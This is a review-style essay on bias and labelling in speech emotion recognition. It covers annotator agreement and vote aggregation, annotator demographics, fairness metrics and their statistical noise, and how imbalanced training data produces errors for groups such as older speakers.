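Researchers commonly use one of two rules to turn votes into a single label. The majority rule requires an emotion to get more than half of the votes, while the plurality rule only requires it to get more votes than any other emotion. A tie for the most votes produces no label under either rule. If five annotators choose neutral, neutral, happiness, anger and sadness, the recording is labeled neutral under the plurality rule but gets no label under the majority rule.

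Chou calculated how much each rule removes:

| Corpus | Lost under majority rule | Lost under plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| IEMOCAP | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| CREMA-D | 35.8% | 8.6% |
| MSP-Podcast 1.10, main emotion | 44.8% | 19.9% |
| MSP-Podcast 1.10, second list | 92.0% | 33.7% |

Annotators can still disagree about the emotion in recordings that are kept in a dataset. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) reports that all three annotators agreed on only 24% of turns in IEMOCAP. Another 51% have a label because two of the three agreed.

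Official tests often leave out the disputed recordings as well. The 2025 challenge excluded clips without an agreed emotion from its test set (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025). The best current scores on natural speech, a little above 0.4, therefore come from clips that are easier to classify.

Filtering for annotator agreement probably removes a larger share of rare emotions than of common ones. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports new labels for two datasets of television dialogue. The turns on which at least four of five annotators agreed were mostly neutral, while rarer emotions usually got only two or three votes. Those datasets include more than speech, but MSP-Podcast shows a similar pattern. Fear and disgust each account for about 2% of the labelled training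 recordings in the 2025 challenge, where a label needs only a plurality of votes, and for under 1% of the *EMO-Debias* test set, where it needs a majority. This comparison is rough because the recordings come from different portions of the corpus.

### Putting the ambiguous recordings back

Riera, Ferrer and colleagues argued early on for testing on every recording. Chou credits them with the only previous study to do so, though they relabelled some emotions, for example by counting excitement as happiness. Lin, Chou and Lee cite Ferrer and colleagues for the warning that testing on a small subset of a corpus may overstate performance.

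Chou measured the effect in 18 experiments, combining six sets of labels from four corpora with three training methods. Models trained on recordings with a majority label had an average macro-F1 of 0.41 when the test set was filtered the same way. The average fell to 0.32 when the test set also included recordings with only a plurality label.

Most of that fall comes from the experiments on second-list emotions, where the majority rule discards so many recordings. In the 12 experiments on main emotions, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.39. The same models averaged only 0.27 on the added recordings alone, which are much harder. A company that tests a product only on clear cases would therefore get a modestly inflated overall score and have little idea how the product handles unclear ones.

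For tests that include tied votes, Chou counted several emotions as correct, so the scores aren't comparable with those above, but they can still show which training data works best. On complete test sets, models trained only on majority-label recordings averaged 0.35, and models trained on all recordings averaged 0.42. On the clearest recordings, models did about equally well with any of the training sets.

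Part of the gain comes from having more data. When Chou cut the MSP-Podcast training sets to the same size, 32,831 recordings each, models trained on a sample of all recordings still scored slightly higher on the complete test than models trained on majority-label recordings (0.387 versus 0.366). Including tied votes didn't always help, since training on plurality-label recordings worked better than training on everything in two of the three set-ups for MSP-Podcast's main emotions. The evidence against discarding all recordings without a majority is fairly strong, but the evidence for keeping every recording is weaker.

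Some corpus makers have started to restore recordings they once removed. EMO-DB, the German acted corpus, came out in 2004 without the recordings on which fewer than 80% of raters agreed. Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues (2025) put them back in *EmoDB 2.0*, so researchers can now test models on them.

### The case for small label sets

Annotators already disagree a great deal when they have only a few emotions to choose from. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives values of 0.48 for IEMOCAP and 0.23 for MSP-Podcast, and cites a test in which people identified IEMOCAP's four main emotions only 69% of the time. With 40 emotions, the experts in *VoiceNet* reached 0.086. If trained psychologists can barely agree on whether a clip conveys a given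 emotion, a model can learn little from their labels.

The *VoiceNet* figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because its experts judged one named emotion at a time, and many of those emotions were deliberately chosen to match the speech poorly. Even when software had ranked the emotion as least likely, or as the opposite of the one it detected, most experts marked it as present in over a third of cases. That could mean the labels are unreliable, or that real speech often carries traces of several emotions.

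A short list of labels can also make agreement look better than it is. Two people who both hear disappointment will choose "sadness" if that is the closest option, and the label won't show what they heard. More specific labels are more useful to later researchers, who can merge disappointment into sadness but can't separate the two if annotators never recorded the difference.

Supporters of filtering make a similar argument about reliability. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) recommends removing recordings with an agreement score below 0.71, so that the remaining labels meet a common standard of reliability. In *Detecting Emotion Primitives from Speech and their use in discerning Categorical Emotions* (2020), predictions of valence, arousal and dominance were much worse on the recordings with the least agreement, and the paper suggests that such recordings may be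 unfit for judging a model. This worry is reasonable where annotators were careless or the audio was poor. But a product in use can't skip callers whose emotions are unclear, so a test without them doesn't measure how it will perform.

Getting enough examples of each emotion is harder. MSP-Podcast has hundreds of hours of speech, but it supplied only 276 recordings of fear for the *EMO-Debias* test, 126 from women and 150 from men. Splitting eight emotions into 40 would leave many with a handful of recordings, too few to train a model or compare groups of speakers.

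Small label sets don't always make studies comparable, because researchers keep different emotions from the same corpus. Rawat (2023) reviewed 50 studies in a bachelor's thesis, *Survey of Affect Representation Schemes used in Automatic Affect Prediction*, and found versions of IEMOCAP with anger, frustration, happiness and sadness, with five or six emotions, and with only anger and happiness. The studies often gave no reason for their choice. *Is It Still Fair?* kept four emotions although its English and Mandarin corpora share the same eight, so comparability doesn't explain its choice either.

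## Whose judgement do the emotion labels record?

An emotion label usually combines several annotators' answers, and a different group of listeners might have produced a different label. People tend to recognize emotion more accurately in speakers from their own culture, but most corpora include little or no information about their annotators.

### From five answers to one label

Suppose five annotators hear the same recording, and three choose anger, one frustration and one neutral. Both the majority rule and the plurality rule would label the recording "anger", as they would if all five had chosen anger.

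Researchers can instead keep the votes as proportions, which preserves the split, or store every annotator's answer. The table shows what each method keeps.

| What the corpus stores | In the example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority or plurality label | Anger | The most common answer |
| Distribution | Anger 0.6, frustration 0.2, neutral 0.2 | How the answers split |
| Individual answers | Annotators 1, 2 and 5: anger; 3: frustration; 4: neutral | Who gave each answer |

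Researchers need each annotator's individual answers to check whether, for instance, older and younger annotators heard the same recording differently, but many corpora don't include those answers. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that take audio as input, restricts its analysis of label distributions to the five of its corpora that include them: CREMA-D, IEMOCAP, MSP-Podcast, BIIC-Podcast and EmotionTalk.

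The choice of label also affects what a model learns. Most classifiers train by minimizing cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, where p is an emotion's share in the label and q is the probability the model gives it. Compare a confident model, which gives anger 0.9 and the other two emotions 0.05 each, with a cautious one that gives exactly the annotators' 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Lower scores are better:

| Label used in training | Confident model | Cautious model |
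|---|---|---|
| Anger only | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Distribution | 1.26 | 0.95 |

Training on the single label rewards the model for ignoring the two annotators who disagreed.

Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared the two kinds of training on Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus of 6,902 clips of acted speech that volunteers recorded themselves. Each clip comes with the emotion the speaker was meant to act and answers from five listeners. Training on distributions hardly changed which emotion the models ranked first, but it brought their probabilities much closer to the listeners' votes, especially on ambiguous clips. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, similarly found that for written text, single labels may give the best F1, while vote shares give predictions that better reflect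 how much annotators vary.

Plurality labels become less reliable as agreement falls. All five listeners agreed on 1,792 of the Italian clips (26%), and they always chose the emotion the speaker was acting. When an emotion won outright with only two votes, it matched the acted emotion less than half the time. Models trained on plurality labels matched 92% of the labels on unanimous test clips, 44% on clips with a two-vote winner and 48% on ties. The software broke ties by taking the emotion listed first, so it could mark a model wrong for predicting an emotion that just as many listeners had chosen.

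Poor audio quality doesn't explain much of the disagreement. When Giordano and colleagues removed the answers that listeners had flagged for it, agreement rose only from 0.476 to 0.501, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Chou lists other possible causes, including annotators who don't care about the task and annotators whose backgrounds lead them to interpret the same voice differently. Researchers would want to remove careless answers and keep real differences in perception, but they can't tell the two apart from a vote count alone.

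### Who the annotators are

For most datasets, nobody outside the original team can find out whose perceptions the labels reflect. Of the 130 datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, 18 gave the annotators' gender, nine gave their age range and 13 gave any information on their race or ethnicity. Dataset makers reported each of these at least four times as often for speakers as for annotators.

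In the few datasets with records, men and women were about equally represented among annotators. The average age range was about 21 to 57, somewhat wider than for speakers. Of the 13 datasets with information on race or ethnicity, eight included White annotators, five included Asian annotators, and one each included Black and Latino annotators. White people were the majority of annotators in seven of those eight datasets and half in the other.

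A research team could therefore recruit a diverse group of speakers and still produce labels that record only how White listeners heard them. Saakyan and colleagues point out that existing methods for correcting an imbalance among speakers may not correct bias from annotators. Adding recordings of Black speakers, for example, wouldn't change how the same annotators hear them.

### Recognizing emotion in one's own group

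The main evidence that an annotator's background matters comes from psychology. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, pooled 97 studies in which people judged emotions expressed by members of their own or another culture. People did better than chance everywhere, which means much of emotional expression is shared. But they were more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group.

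This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it. Majority-group members also judged minorities' emotions less accurately than minorities judged theirs. If most annotators come from the majority, as the few available records suggest, the labels are likely to be least accurate for minority speakers.

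Critics questioned whether the pooled studies were designed well enough to test for an own-group advantage, and asked whether differences in how clearly people expressed the emotions could explain some of the results. The review also covers nonvocal expression.

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021), a later review of voices alone, pooled 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultures and listeners from 44. Listeners again recognised emotions more accurately in speakers from their own culture, and this advantage grew with the cultural distance between speaker and listener. Neither review tested labels in a training corpus, but corpus annotators do much the same task as the listeners in these experiments.

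### Men's and women's votes

Woan-Shiuan Chien, Chi-Chun Lee and Shreya Upadhyay at National Tsing Hua University have studied gender differences among annotators as well as speakers. Chien and Lee's *Tutorial on Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Emotion Recognition Systems* gives an example from BIIC-Podcast, the Mandarin corpus, of how annotators' gender can affect a label. Two annotators hear a clip as neutral and three hear happiness, so the label is happiness, but the men's votes alone would have made it neutral.

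*Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness* (Chien and Lee, 2023) examined how often this happens in 7,362 turns from IEMOCAP, which had six outside annotators, two men and four women. It derived one label from the men's votes and one from the women's, and compared each with the official label. *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness* (Chien and Lee, 2024) repeated the analysis on 61,469 clips from BIIC-Podcast, which had 30 men and 59 women as annotators. The table shows how often each group's label matched the official one.

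| Official label | IEMOCAP, men | IEMOCAP, women | BIIC-Podcast, men | BIIC-Podcast, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 35% | 77% | 69% |
| Happiness | 92% | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Anger | 91% | 51% | 87% | 73% |
| Sadness | 86% | 54% | 72% | 81% |
| Frustration | 29% | 76% | Not studied | Not studied |

Chien and Lee also give overall figures of 81% for men and 60% for women on IEMOCAP, and 64% and 70% on BIIC-Podcast. The 64% must be wrong, because men matched at least 72% of the labels for every emotion. Weighting the rows by the number of clips gives about 75% for men and 60% for women on IEMOCAP, and 76% and 78% on BIIC-Podcast.

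The large gap on IEMOCAP is based on only two men and four women, so it is weak evidence about men and women in general. Most turns also had only three annotators, so whichever sex supplied two of them could decide the label. With 89 annotators, the overall gap nearly disappears, although differences of 8 to 15 percentage points remain for individual emotions.

Agreement among annotators of the same gender is not clearly higher than agreement across the whole group, as it should be if gender were the main source of disagreement. On IEMOCAP, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 among men, 0.43 among women and 0.45 overall. On BIIC-Podcast it was 0.37, 0.41 and 0.42. Chien and Lee see gender as the primary cause of bias on IEMOCAP, but a difference of 0.02 between the men and the whole group is weak support for that. Individual differences seem to matter at least as much, so two panels, each with equal numbers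 of men and women, could still produce quite different labels.

In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee looked at the speakers' gender instead. They trained models on about 49,000 English clips from MSP-Podcast, split almost evenly between men and women, and adapted them to Mandarin. When the models had to separate anger from other emotions on BIIC-Podcast, the direction of the gender gap depended on the method. One method reached an average recall of 58% for men and 70% for women, while another reached 64% for men and 48% for women (guessing gives 50%). The two corpora also had different annotators, so the study can't separate the effect of changing speakers from that of changing annotators.

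According to the tutorial, Chien, Upadhyay and Lee trained one model on IEMOCAP to ignore the speaker's gender and another to ignore the annotators' gender. Each model reduced the disparity it targeted but substantially increased the other.

### Anger in African American Vernacular English

The most detailed test of how annotators' backgrounds affect the measured bias of emotion software uses tweets, not speech. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, including the use of "be" for habitual actions, as in "I be out every Friday".

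The researchers started with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. Software scored each tweet for features of the dialect, including grammar, slang and some uses of profanity. They sampled 875 tweets, about half with high scores. Twelve annotators rated seven emotions in each tweet as absent, slight or strong. Three of the annotators were African American and fluent in the dialect, and only their ratings counted for the high-scoring tweets.

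The main measure was the false positive rate for anger:

false positive rate = tweets wrongly marked as angry ÷ all tweets whose label shows no anger

SpanEmo, a widely used text model, had a false positive rate of 25% on tweets with few or no dialect features and 60% on tweets with many. The other three of the four best models also had rates more than twice as high on dialect tweets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since superseded, had the largest ratio, 2.8, although its overall false positive rate was much lower, at about 12%. It also missed joy four times as often in dialect tweets.

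The models generally agreed more with the nine annotators who didn't speak the dialect than with the three who did. Profanity seems to be part of the reason. The n-word, which speakers of the dialect may use in a reclaimed sense, influenced the non-speakers' ratings most, the models' predictions less, and the speakers' ratings least.

However, the fluent annotators marked more anger than the outsiders did. They also marked more of every other emotion except disgust, which outsiders marked more often in dialect tweets. The results therefore fit a model that relies too much on certain words better than one that merely copies a tendency among outsiders to see anger.

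Some of the difference in error rates may also come from the labelling procedure, because one or two people labelled each dialect tweet, while the other tweets had more than three annotators on average. Dorn and colleagues also found that several models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a median correlation of 0.27). Most of those tweets had no human labels, so this result alone doesn't show that the predictions were wrong.

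None of these figures can be carried over to speech, because a text model processes spelling and swear words, while speech emotion recognition works mainly from sound. In a related experiment, *Cultural in-group advantage* had 72 African American students, 102 European American students and 60 international students from Africa and Europe judge emotions in African American and European American faces and voices. The students sometimes showed an advantage in judging their own cultural group and, less often, their own racial group. This makes it plausible that annotators from outside a community would mislabel some of its speech, but a direct test of a speech model would need recordings in the dialect with labels from fluent listeners.

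### How equal scores can hide a shared bias

If the labels contain a stereotype, a model can repeat it and still look fair. For example, annotators might label 1,000 recordings of calm speakers from each of two groups and wrongly hear anger in 50 from the first group and 200 from the second. A model that reproduces every label would be scored as perfectly accurate for both groups, yet it would call calm speakers angry four times as often in the second group.

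Comparing how often the model outputs anger would reveal a difference between the groups, but it wouldn't show whether the second group was really angrier. To find out, researchers would need evidence besides the original labels, such as judgements from listeners in the speakers' own community or reports from the speakers themselves. More recordings labelled by the same annotators would only give the model more examples of the same mistake.

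### Perceived or felt emotion?

Many researchers would argue that models should predict perceived emotion. Nobody can observe a feeling directly, but several listeners can judge the same recording and others can check their answers. Some products, including call centre software, also need predictions of perceived emotion, though clinical tools do not.

Giordano and colleagues take a middle position. They treat predicting the acted emotion, the listeners' most common answer and the full distribution of answers as different tasks, and say researchers should state which one they are attempting. Their models had an average recall of 0.83 for the acted emotion and 0.75 for the most common answer, but they don't treat this as evidence that acted labels are better, because the two tasks differ. They also distinguish agreement from relevance, since a panel could agree perfectly and still be answering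 the wrong question for a given use.

The case for using perceived emotion as the label is strong when the annotators resemble the people whose perceptions matter, but much weaker when a product's users come from communities the annotators don't know well.

Self-reported emotion can expose mistakes that outside annotators share with a model. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network whose users tag each post with their own mood. In all 18 comparisons, conventional text classifiers confused positive and negative moods more often for men than for women.

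They then checked whether people make the same mistake, using a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events. Annotators who read them with the emotion word removed chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. A benchmark with labels from such annotators would count some misreadings of men as correct. This evidence also comes from text, and the gap could be much larger or smaller for voices.

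Self-reports have their own errors. People may hide a feeling or struggle to name it, and Smirnov and colleagues cite research in which men report more difficulty than women in describing their feelings. TalkLife users also choose their tags for an audience. Even accurately reported sadness may be inaudible. If a grieving caller keeps a steady voice, listeners and models may be unable to detect the grief from the sound.

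Saakyan and colleagues' review includes 61 datasets with documented label sources. Of these, 14 used self-ratings, and seven of the 14 also used outside annotators. Where both exist, researchers can compare them to check whether listeners misread one group more than another. Self-ratings are hard to collect for a corpus built from existing podcasts, because researchers would have to trace the speakers and ask them to remember how they felt during a few seconds of an old conversation.

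## How are differences between groups of speakers measured?

Researchers look for bias in a speech emotion model by scoring it separately on each group's recordings and comparing the scores. For anger, they can compare the share of a group's angry recordings that the model labels correctly, the share of the group's other recordings that it wrongly labels angry, or the share of all the group's recordings that it labels angry. The same model can show a gap between groups on one of these measures but not on another, and the comparisons become unreliable when a group has few recordings.

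### Four measures applied to one model

Suppose a model has to label every recording as either angry or sad. The test set has 100 recordings of each emotion from women and 100 of each from men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Angry recordings labelled angry | 80 | 60 |
| Angry recordings labelled sad | 20 | 40 |
| Sad recordings labelled sad | 60 | 80 |
| Sad recordings labelled angry | 40 | 20 |

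Average recall is 70% for both men and women, so it shows no difference between them. But the model misses twice as many angry men as angry women, and twice as many sad women as sad men.

The true-positive-rate gap picks this up. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and with K emotions the gap is

TPR gap = √[ (1/K) Σ (TPR for women − TPR for men)² ]

where the sum runs over the emotions. Here it is √[(0.20² + 0.20²) ÷ 2] = 0.20. Squaring the differences stops them from cancelling out. With three or more groups, *CO-VADA* averages over every pair of groups as well as every emotion.

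The false-positive-rate gap uses the same formula, but with the share of recordings of other emotions that the model wrongly labels with a given emotion. In the example, the model labels 40% of women's sad recordings and 20% of men's as angry. For sadness the two rates are swapped, so this gap is also 0.20. A model satisfies a standard called equalized odds if both gaps are zero, and the weaker standard of equal opportunity if only the true positive rates match.

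The demographic parity gap ignores the correct labels and looks only at the model's output. For each emotion, it takes the group whose prediction rate is furthest from the rate for all speakers:

Parity gap = √[ (1/K) Σ max (group's rate − overall rate)² ]

The model labels 120 of 200 women's recordings (60%) and 80 of 200 men's (40%) as anger, compared with 50% overall. The rates are reversed for sadness, so the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate is 0.10 for both emotions.

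The fourth measure, which Lin and colleagues use in *Emo-bias*, subtracts men's F1 from women's for each emotion. Averaging the absolute values gives one figure for the whole corpus:

F1 difference = (1/K) Σ |F1 for women − F1 for men|

If F1 for anger is 0.73 for women and 0.67 for men, and the reverse for sadness, the average absolute difference is 0.06, but the signed differences cancel out and average zero. This also happens in practice. In *Emo-bias*, models trained on BIIC-Podcast had only a slightly higher macro-F1 for women, despite differences of more than 20 points in opposite directions on neutral and happiness.

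The same model has produced gaps of 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06, so it is risky to compare figures from studies that use different measures. Even measures with the same name can differ. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026), a study of gender bias in speech language models, averages its true-positive-rate gaps over emotions instead of taking a root mean square. If one emotion out of six had a gap of 0.60 and the others had none, a plain average would give 0.10 and the root mean square 0.24.

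The published formulas aren't always reliable either. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities* (Lin et al.) omits the division by the number of emotions from its parity formula, which should make the result about 2.4 times as large on CREMA-D. Yet that paper and *CO-VADA* both report a parity gap of 0.103 for what seems to be the same model, with identical macro-F1 and true-positive-rate gap, so at least one of the printed formulas can't be the one used to calculate the parity gap.

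### When groups differ in their mix of emotions

Demographic parity counts any difference in output between groups as bias, including correct ones. *CO-VADA*'s counts for one of CREMA-D's five test parts show that neutral is the label for 250 of 368 recordings by men (68%) and 263 of 531 by women (50%). A model that reproduced every label would have no gap in true-positive or false-positive rate, but it would output neutral much more often for men. Its parity gap across the six emotions would be about 0.05, half the ordinary model's gap.

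This conflict is general. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, Lin and colleagues explain that a model can't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds if the groups differ in their mix of labels and the model's predictions carry any information about those labels. Researchers have to choose between the two measures based partly on how much they trust the labels, since only demographic parity can reveal a difference in output that the model has copied from its annotators.

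Parity can also miss differences in accuracy, because a model can output an emotion equally often for two groups and still be much less accurate for one of them. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a model to remove information about the speaker's gender. On MSP-Podcast, with WavLM as the encoder, the parity gap fell from 0.12 to 0.03, which on its own would suggest that the training had worked, but the true-positive-rate gap rose from 0.19 to 0.52.

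F1 also depends on the mix of labels. Suppose a model finds 70% of happy recordings and wrongly labels 10% of the others happy, for women and men alike. If 40% of women's recordings are happy but only 10% of men's, F1 will be 0.76 for women and 0.54 for men. The error rates are the same for both groups, but false alarms make up a larger share of the "happy" output when happy recordings are rare. Some of the differences in *Emo-bias* could come from differences in the mix of labels.

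The false-positive-rate gap can make a serious problem look trivial when an emotion is rare. The test set that *EMO-Debias* takes from MSP-Podcast has more than 16,000 recordings from each gender, and under 1% of them convey fear. If a model wrongly labelled 1% of women's non-fear recordings and 2% of men's as fear, the gap would be only 0.01. But the model would mislabel about 320 of the men's recordings, more than twice the number that really convey fear.

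### Inaccurate models can look fair

A model that guesses at random is equally bad for everyone and therefore scores well on fairness. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities* includes one as a baseline on CREMA-D:

| Model | Macro-F1 | True-positive-rate gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| Random guesser | 0.360 | 0.060 | 0.015 |

The ordinary model's gaps are larger than usual because the researchers deliberately skewed its training data, with about 20 recordings from one gender for every one from the other within each emotion. Still, every usable model in the study had larger gaps than the random guesser. A model that gave every recording the same label would have gaps of zero.

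Models that are merely inaccurate can also appear fair. *Emo-bias* compared 15 speech encoders with a conventional summary of the sound's frequencies. With the conventional features, F1 differed between women and men by an average of 2.7 points across six corpora, compared with 4.9 to 6.3 points for the encoders. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to low accuracy, since an emotion that a model almost never recognizes has an F1 near zero for both women and men. A fairness score should therefore be reported with an accuracy score, preferably one for each group.

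### Small test groups

The CREMA-D test part described above has only seven sad recordings by men. If a model recognizes one more or one fewer of them, men's recall for sadness changes by 14 percentage points.

The standard error of a recall score shows how far it typically strays from the true value by chance. For a true recall p and n recordings, it is √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. With p = 0.65, the standard error is 18 points for the seven recordings by men and 8 points for the 35 by women. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 20 points, so a model that recognizes sadness equally well in men and women could easily show a gap of that size. For fear in the much larger MSP-Podcast test set, the same calculation gives about 6 points.

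Averaging over emotions doesn't remove this noise, because squaring makes every chance difference positive, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Even if a model's true recall were 65% for both women and men on all six emotions, its measured true-positive-rate gap on this test part would typically be around 0.13 instead of zero.

That figure assumes each recording counts only towards its majority emotion. Many CREMA-D studies let a recording count towards several emotions, which gives each emotion more recordings and reduces the noise. The random guesser ignores the recording, so its gap of 0.06 must come from chance and gives a rough idea of the noise. The ordinary model's gap of 0.278 is well above that, but a difference of a few hundredths between two methods for reducing bias may be due to chance.

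Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity have this upward tilt throughout machine learning. For the variance between groups, they derive its exact size:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The correction estimates the last term and subtracts it. To get an error range, researchers often resample the test data many times and recalculate the measure each time. Resampling adds more noise, which Lum and colleagues also correct for. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences, the uncorrected ranges never included the right answer, while the doubly corrected ranges did 99.7% of the time. On American census data, the uncorrected method showed clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected ranges included zero.

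The overestimate of bias grows as researchers divide the same data into more groups. A model could appear more biased across 18 combinations of age, race and sex than across two sexes only because each combination has fewer recordings. Leaving out the smallest groups would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalize the people in them.

Recordings from one person also resemble each other, so the standard errors above are probably too small. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* recommends resampling whole speakers instead of single recordings.

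### Differences between individual speakers

A model can have equal scores for women and men and still fail badly for particular people in both groups. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) therefore calculates performance for each speaker first and then compares speakers. This also prevents a few speakers with many recordings from dominating the score, but it requires enough recordings from each person.

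Another approach asks whether a model treats similar recordings alike. The consistency score compares the model's output for each recording with the average output for the k recordings most similar to it:

Consistency = 1 − average of |output − average output for the k nearest recordings|

A score of 1 is ideal. The measure's weak point is its definition of "similar", which usually comes from a speech encoder that may have its own biases. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites work by Chien and Lee in which making a model fairer between groups reduced its consistency.

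### Weighted Attribute Fairness

The measures above usually compare speakers by one characteristic at a time. If a model makes more errors on older women, separate comparisons by age and by sex can't show how much each contributes. Ogunnubi and colleagues propose Weighted Attribute Fairness, which trains a second model to predict the recognition model's errors from several characteristics at once.

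They first calculate an error for each recording and emotion. For anger, the error is −ln q if the recording is angry and −ln(1 − q) if it is not, where q is the probability the model gave to anger. An angry recording with q = 0.9 has an error of 0.11, and one with q = 0.3 has an error of 1.20.

They then code each speaker as +1 or −1 on four characteristics, with +1 for the categories they call privileged: male, Caucasian, not Hispanic, and aged 20 to 35. The second model receives these codes along with 100 numbers describing the sound of the recording, which should account for errors that have other causes. The model's weight for each characteristic is the fairness score. A positive score means larger errors for the privileged category, a negative score means larger errors for everyone else, and zero means the characteristic makes no difference.

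To validate the method, Ogunnubi and colleagues simulated model outputs for CREMA-D and planted errors for chosen combinations, such as anger in young men. They then checked how closely each measure tracked the statistical dependence between the speakers' characteristics and the errors. The correlation was 0.82 for the new weights, −0.79 for the false positive rate, −0.63 for demographic parity and 0.59 for equal opportunity. The new weights' tiny lead over the false positive rate disappears when the comparison uses ranks (0.60 against −0.61). All the planted errors also fell on privileged categories, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method gets the direction of a bias right.

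They applied it to two models trained on CREMA-D, one using WavLM and the other a similar encoder called HuBERT. In both, the same characteristic had the largest weight for each emotion:

| Emotion | Weight for sex, HuBERT | Weight for sex, WavLM | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | Race |
| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | Age |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | Sex |
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 | Sex |
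| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | Race |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | Sex |

Sex had the largest weights overall, mainly because errors on happiness were larger for men. Since sex is coded as +1 or −1, a weight of 0.18 means a difference of 0.36 in predicted error between men and women. This is roughly equivalent to the model giving the right answer 30% less probability for men. No weight for race, age or ethnicity exceeded 0.08 in either direction.

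This reading of the weights assumes that the second model is linear. Ogunnubi and colleagues call it linear in one place and a network with a hidden layer in another, and such a network doesn't have a single weight for each characteristic and emotion. But a linear model adds up separate effects, so it can't fully capture an error that occurs only for a combination of characteristics, such as being an older woman. That weakens the claim that the method reveals how characteristics act jointly.

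The way they divided the data is a bigger concern. They put 80% of the recordings in the training set and 20% in the test set, keeping the emotions in proportion, but don't mention keeping each speaker's recordings in only one set. A random split would put nearly every actor in both sets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven published systems on four corpora and found that accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when none of the test speakers had appeared in training. The weights may therefore partly reflect which actors' voices the models had memorized, and could look quite different for new speakers.

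## How does a gap in the data become an error in the model?

Gaps in the data cause errors in three main ways. If a group's voices are rare, the model has too few examples to learn how they vary. If women's and men's recordings carry different mixes of emotion labels, the speaker's sex, which is usually audible, becomes a clue to the label. If an emotion is missing from the label set, the model has to label it as a different one. When the test recordings have the same gap as the training recordings, the score doesn't reveal these errors.

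### Voices that are too rare

Training reduces a model's average error over all training recordings, so a group that supplies 5% of them has only about 5% of the influence. Suppose slow, quiet speech conveys sadness 80% of the time in young speakers but only 30% of the time in old ones, because many older people always talk that way. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will learn a blend. If 95% of the recordings come from young speakers, it will give slow, quiet speech a probability of sadness of

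0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.78

which is nearly right for the young and far too high for the old. Equal numbers would bring the figure to 0.55, which is wrong for both. To do well on both groups, the model has to detect the speaker's age and learn a separate pattern for each. That takes enough older voices to separate what they share from the habits of a few individuals, and CREMA-D's 492 recordings of people aged 60 or over come from only about six actors.

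Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition*, measured what happens when an age group is missing from the training data. They combined six corpora and divided the speakers at age 60. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged across emotions and weighted by how common each emotion is.

| Training data (same language as the test) | Older English speakers | Younger English speakers | Older Mandarin speakers | Younger Mandarin speakers |
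|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other age group only | 40 | 28 | 27 | 15 |
| Same age group only | 55 | 70 | 57 | 97 |
| Both age groups | 67 | 75 | 60 | 97 |

For recognizing emotion in older English speakers, 28,200 training recordings of younger adults were less useful than 1,464 recordings of older ones. But the younger voices helped a lot once the training data also included some older speakers.

The older and younger speakers come largely from different corpora, so a model trained only on younger adults often lacked examples of both older voices and the conditions they were recorded in. The test therefore can't fully separate the effect of age from the effect of recording conditions. One of the corpora, TESS, has two actresses, one of them over 60. Her voice makes up 48% of the older English training recordings and 43% of the test recordings, so the score of 55 partly reflects how well the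 model learned her voice.

*EM2LDL* (2025), which introduces a corpus of people switching between English, Mandarin and Cantonese, trained models on one sex and tested them on the other. It measured the distance between the predicted mix of emotions and the raters' votes, where 0 is perfect. With the best encoder overall, the distance was 0.85 after training on both sexes, 0.88 for women after training only on men, and 0.90 for men after training only on women. These differences are small, and the comparison has no model trained and tested on the same sex. Men may have been harder to read in this corpus, since the models tested on them did worse despite having almost three times as much training data.

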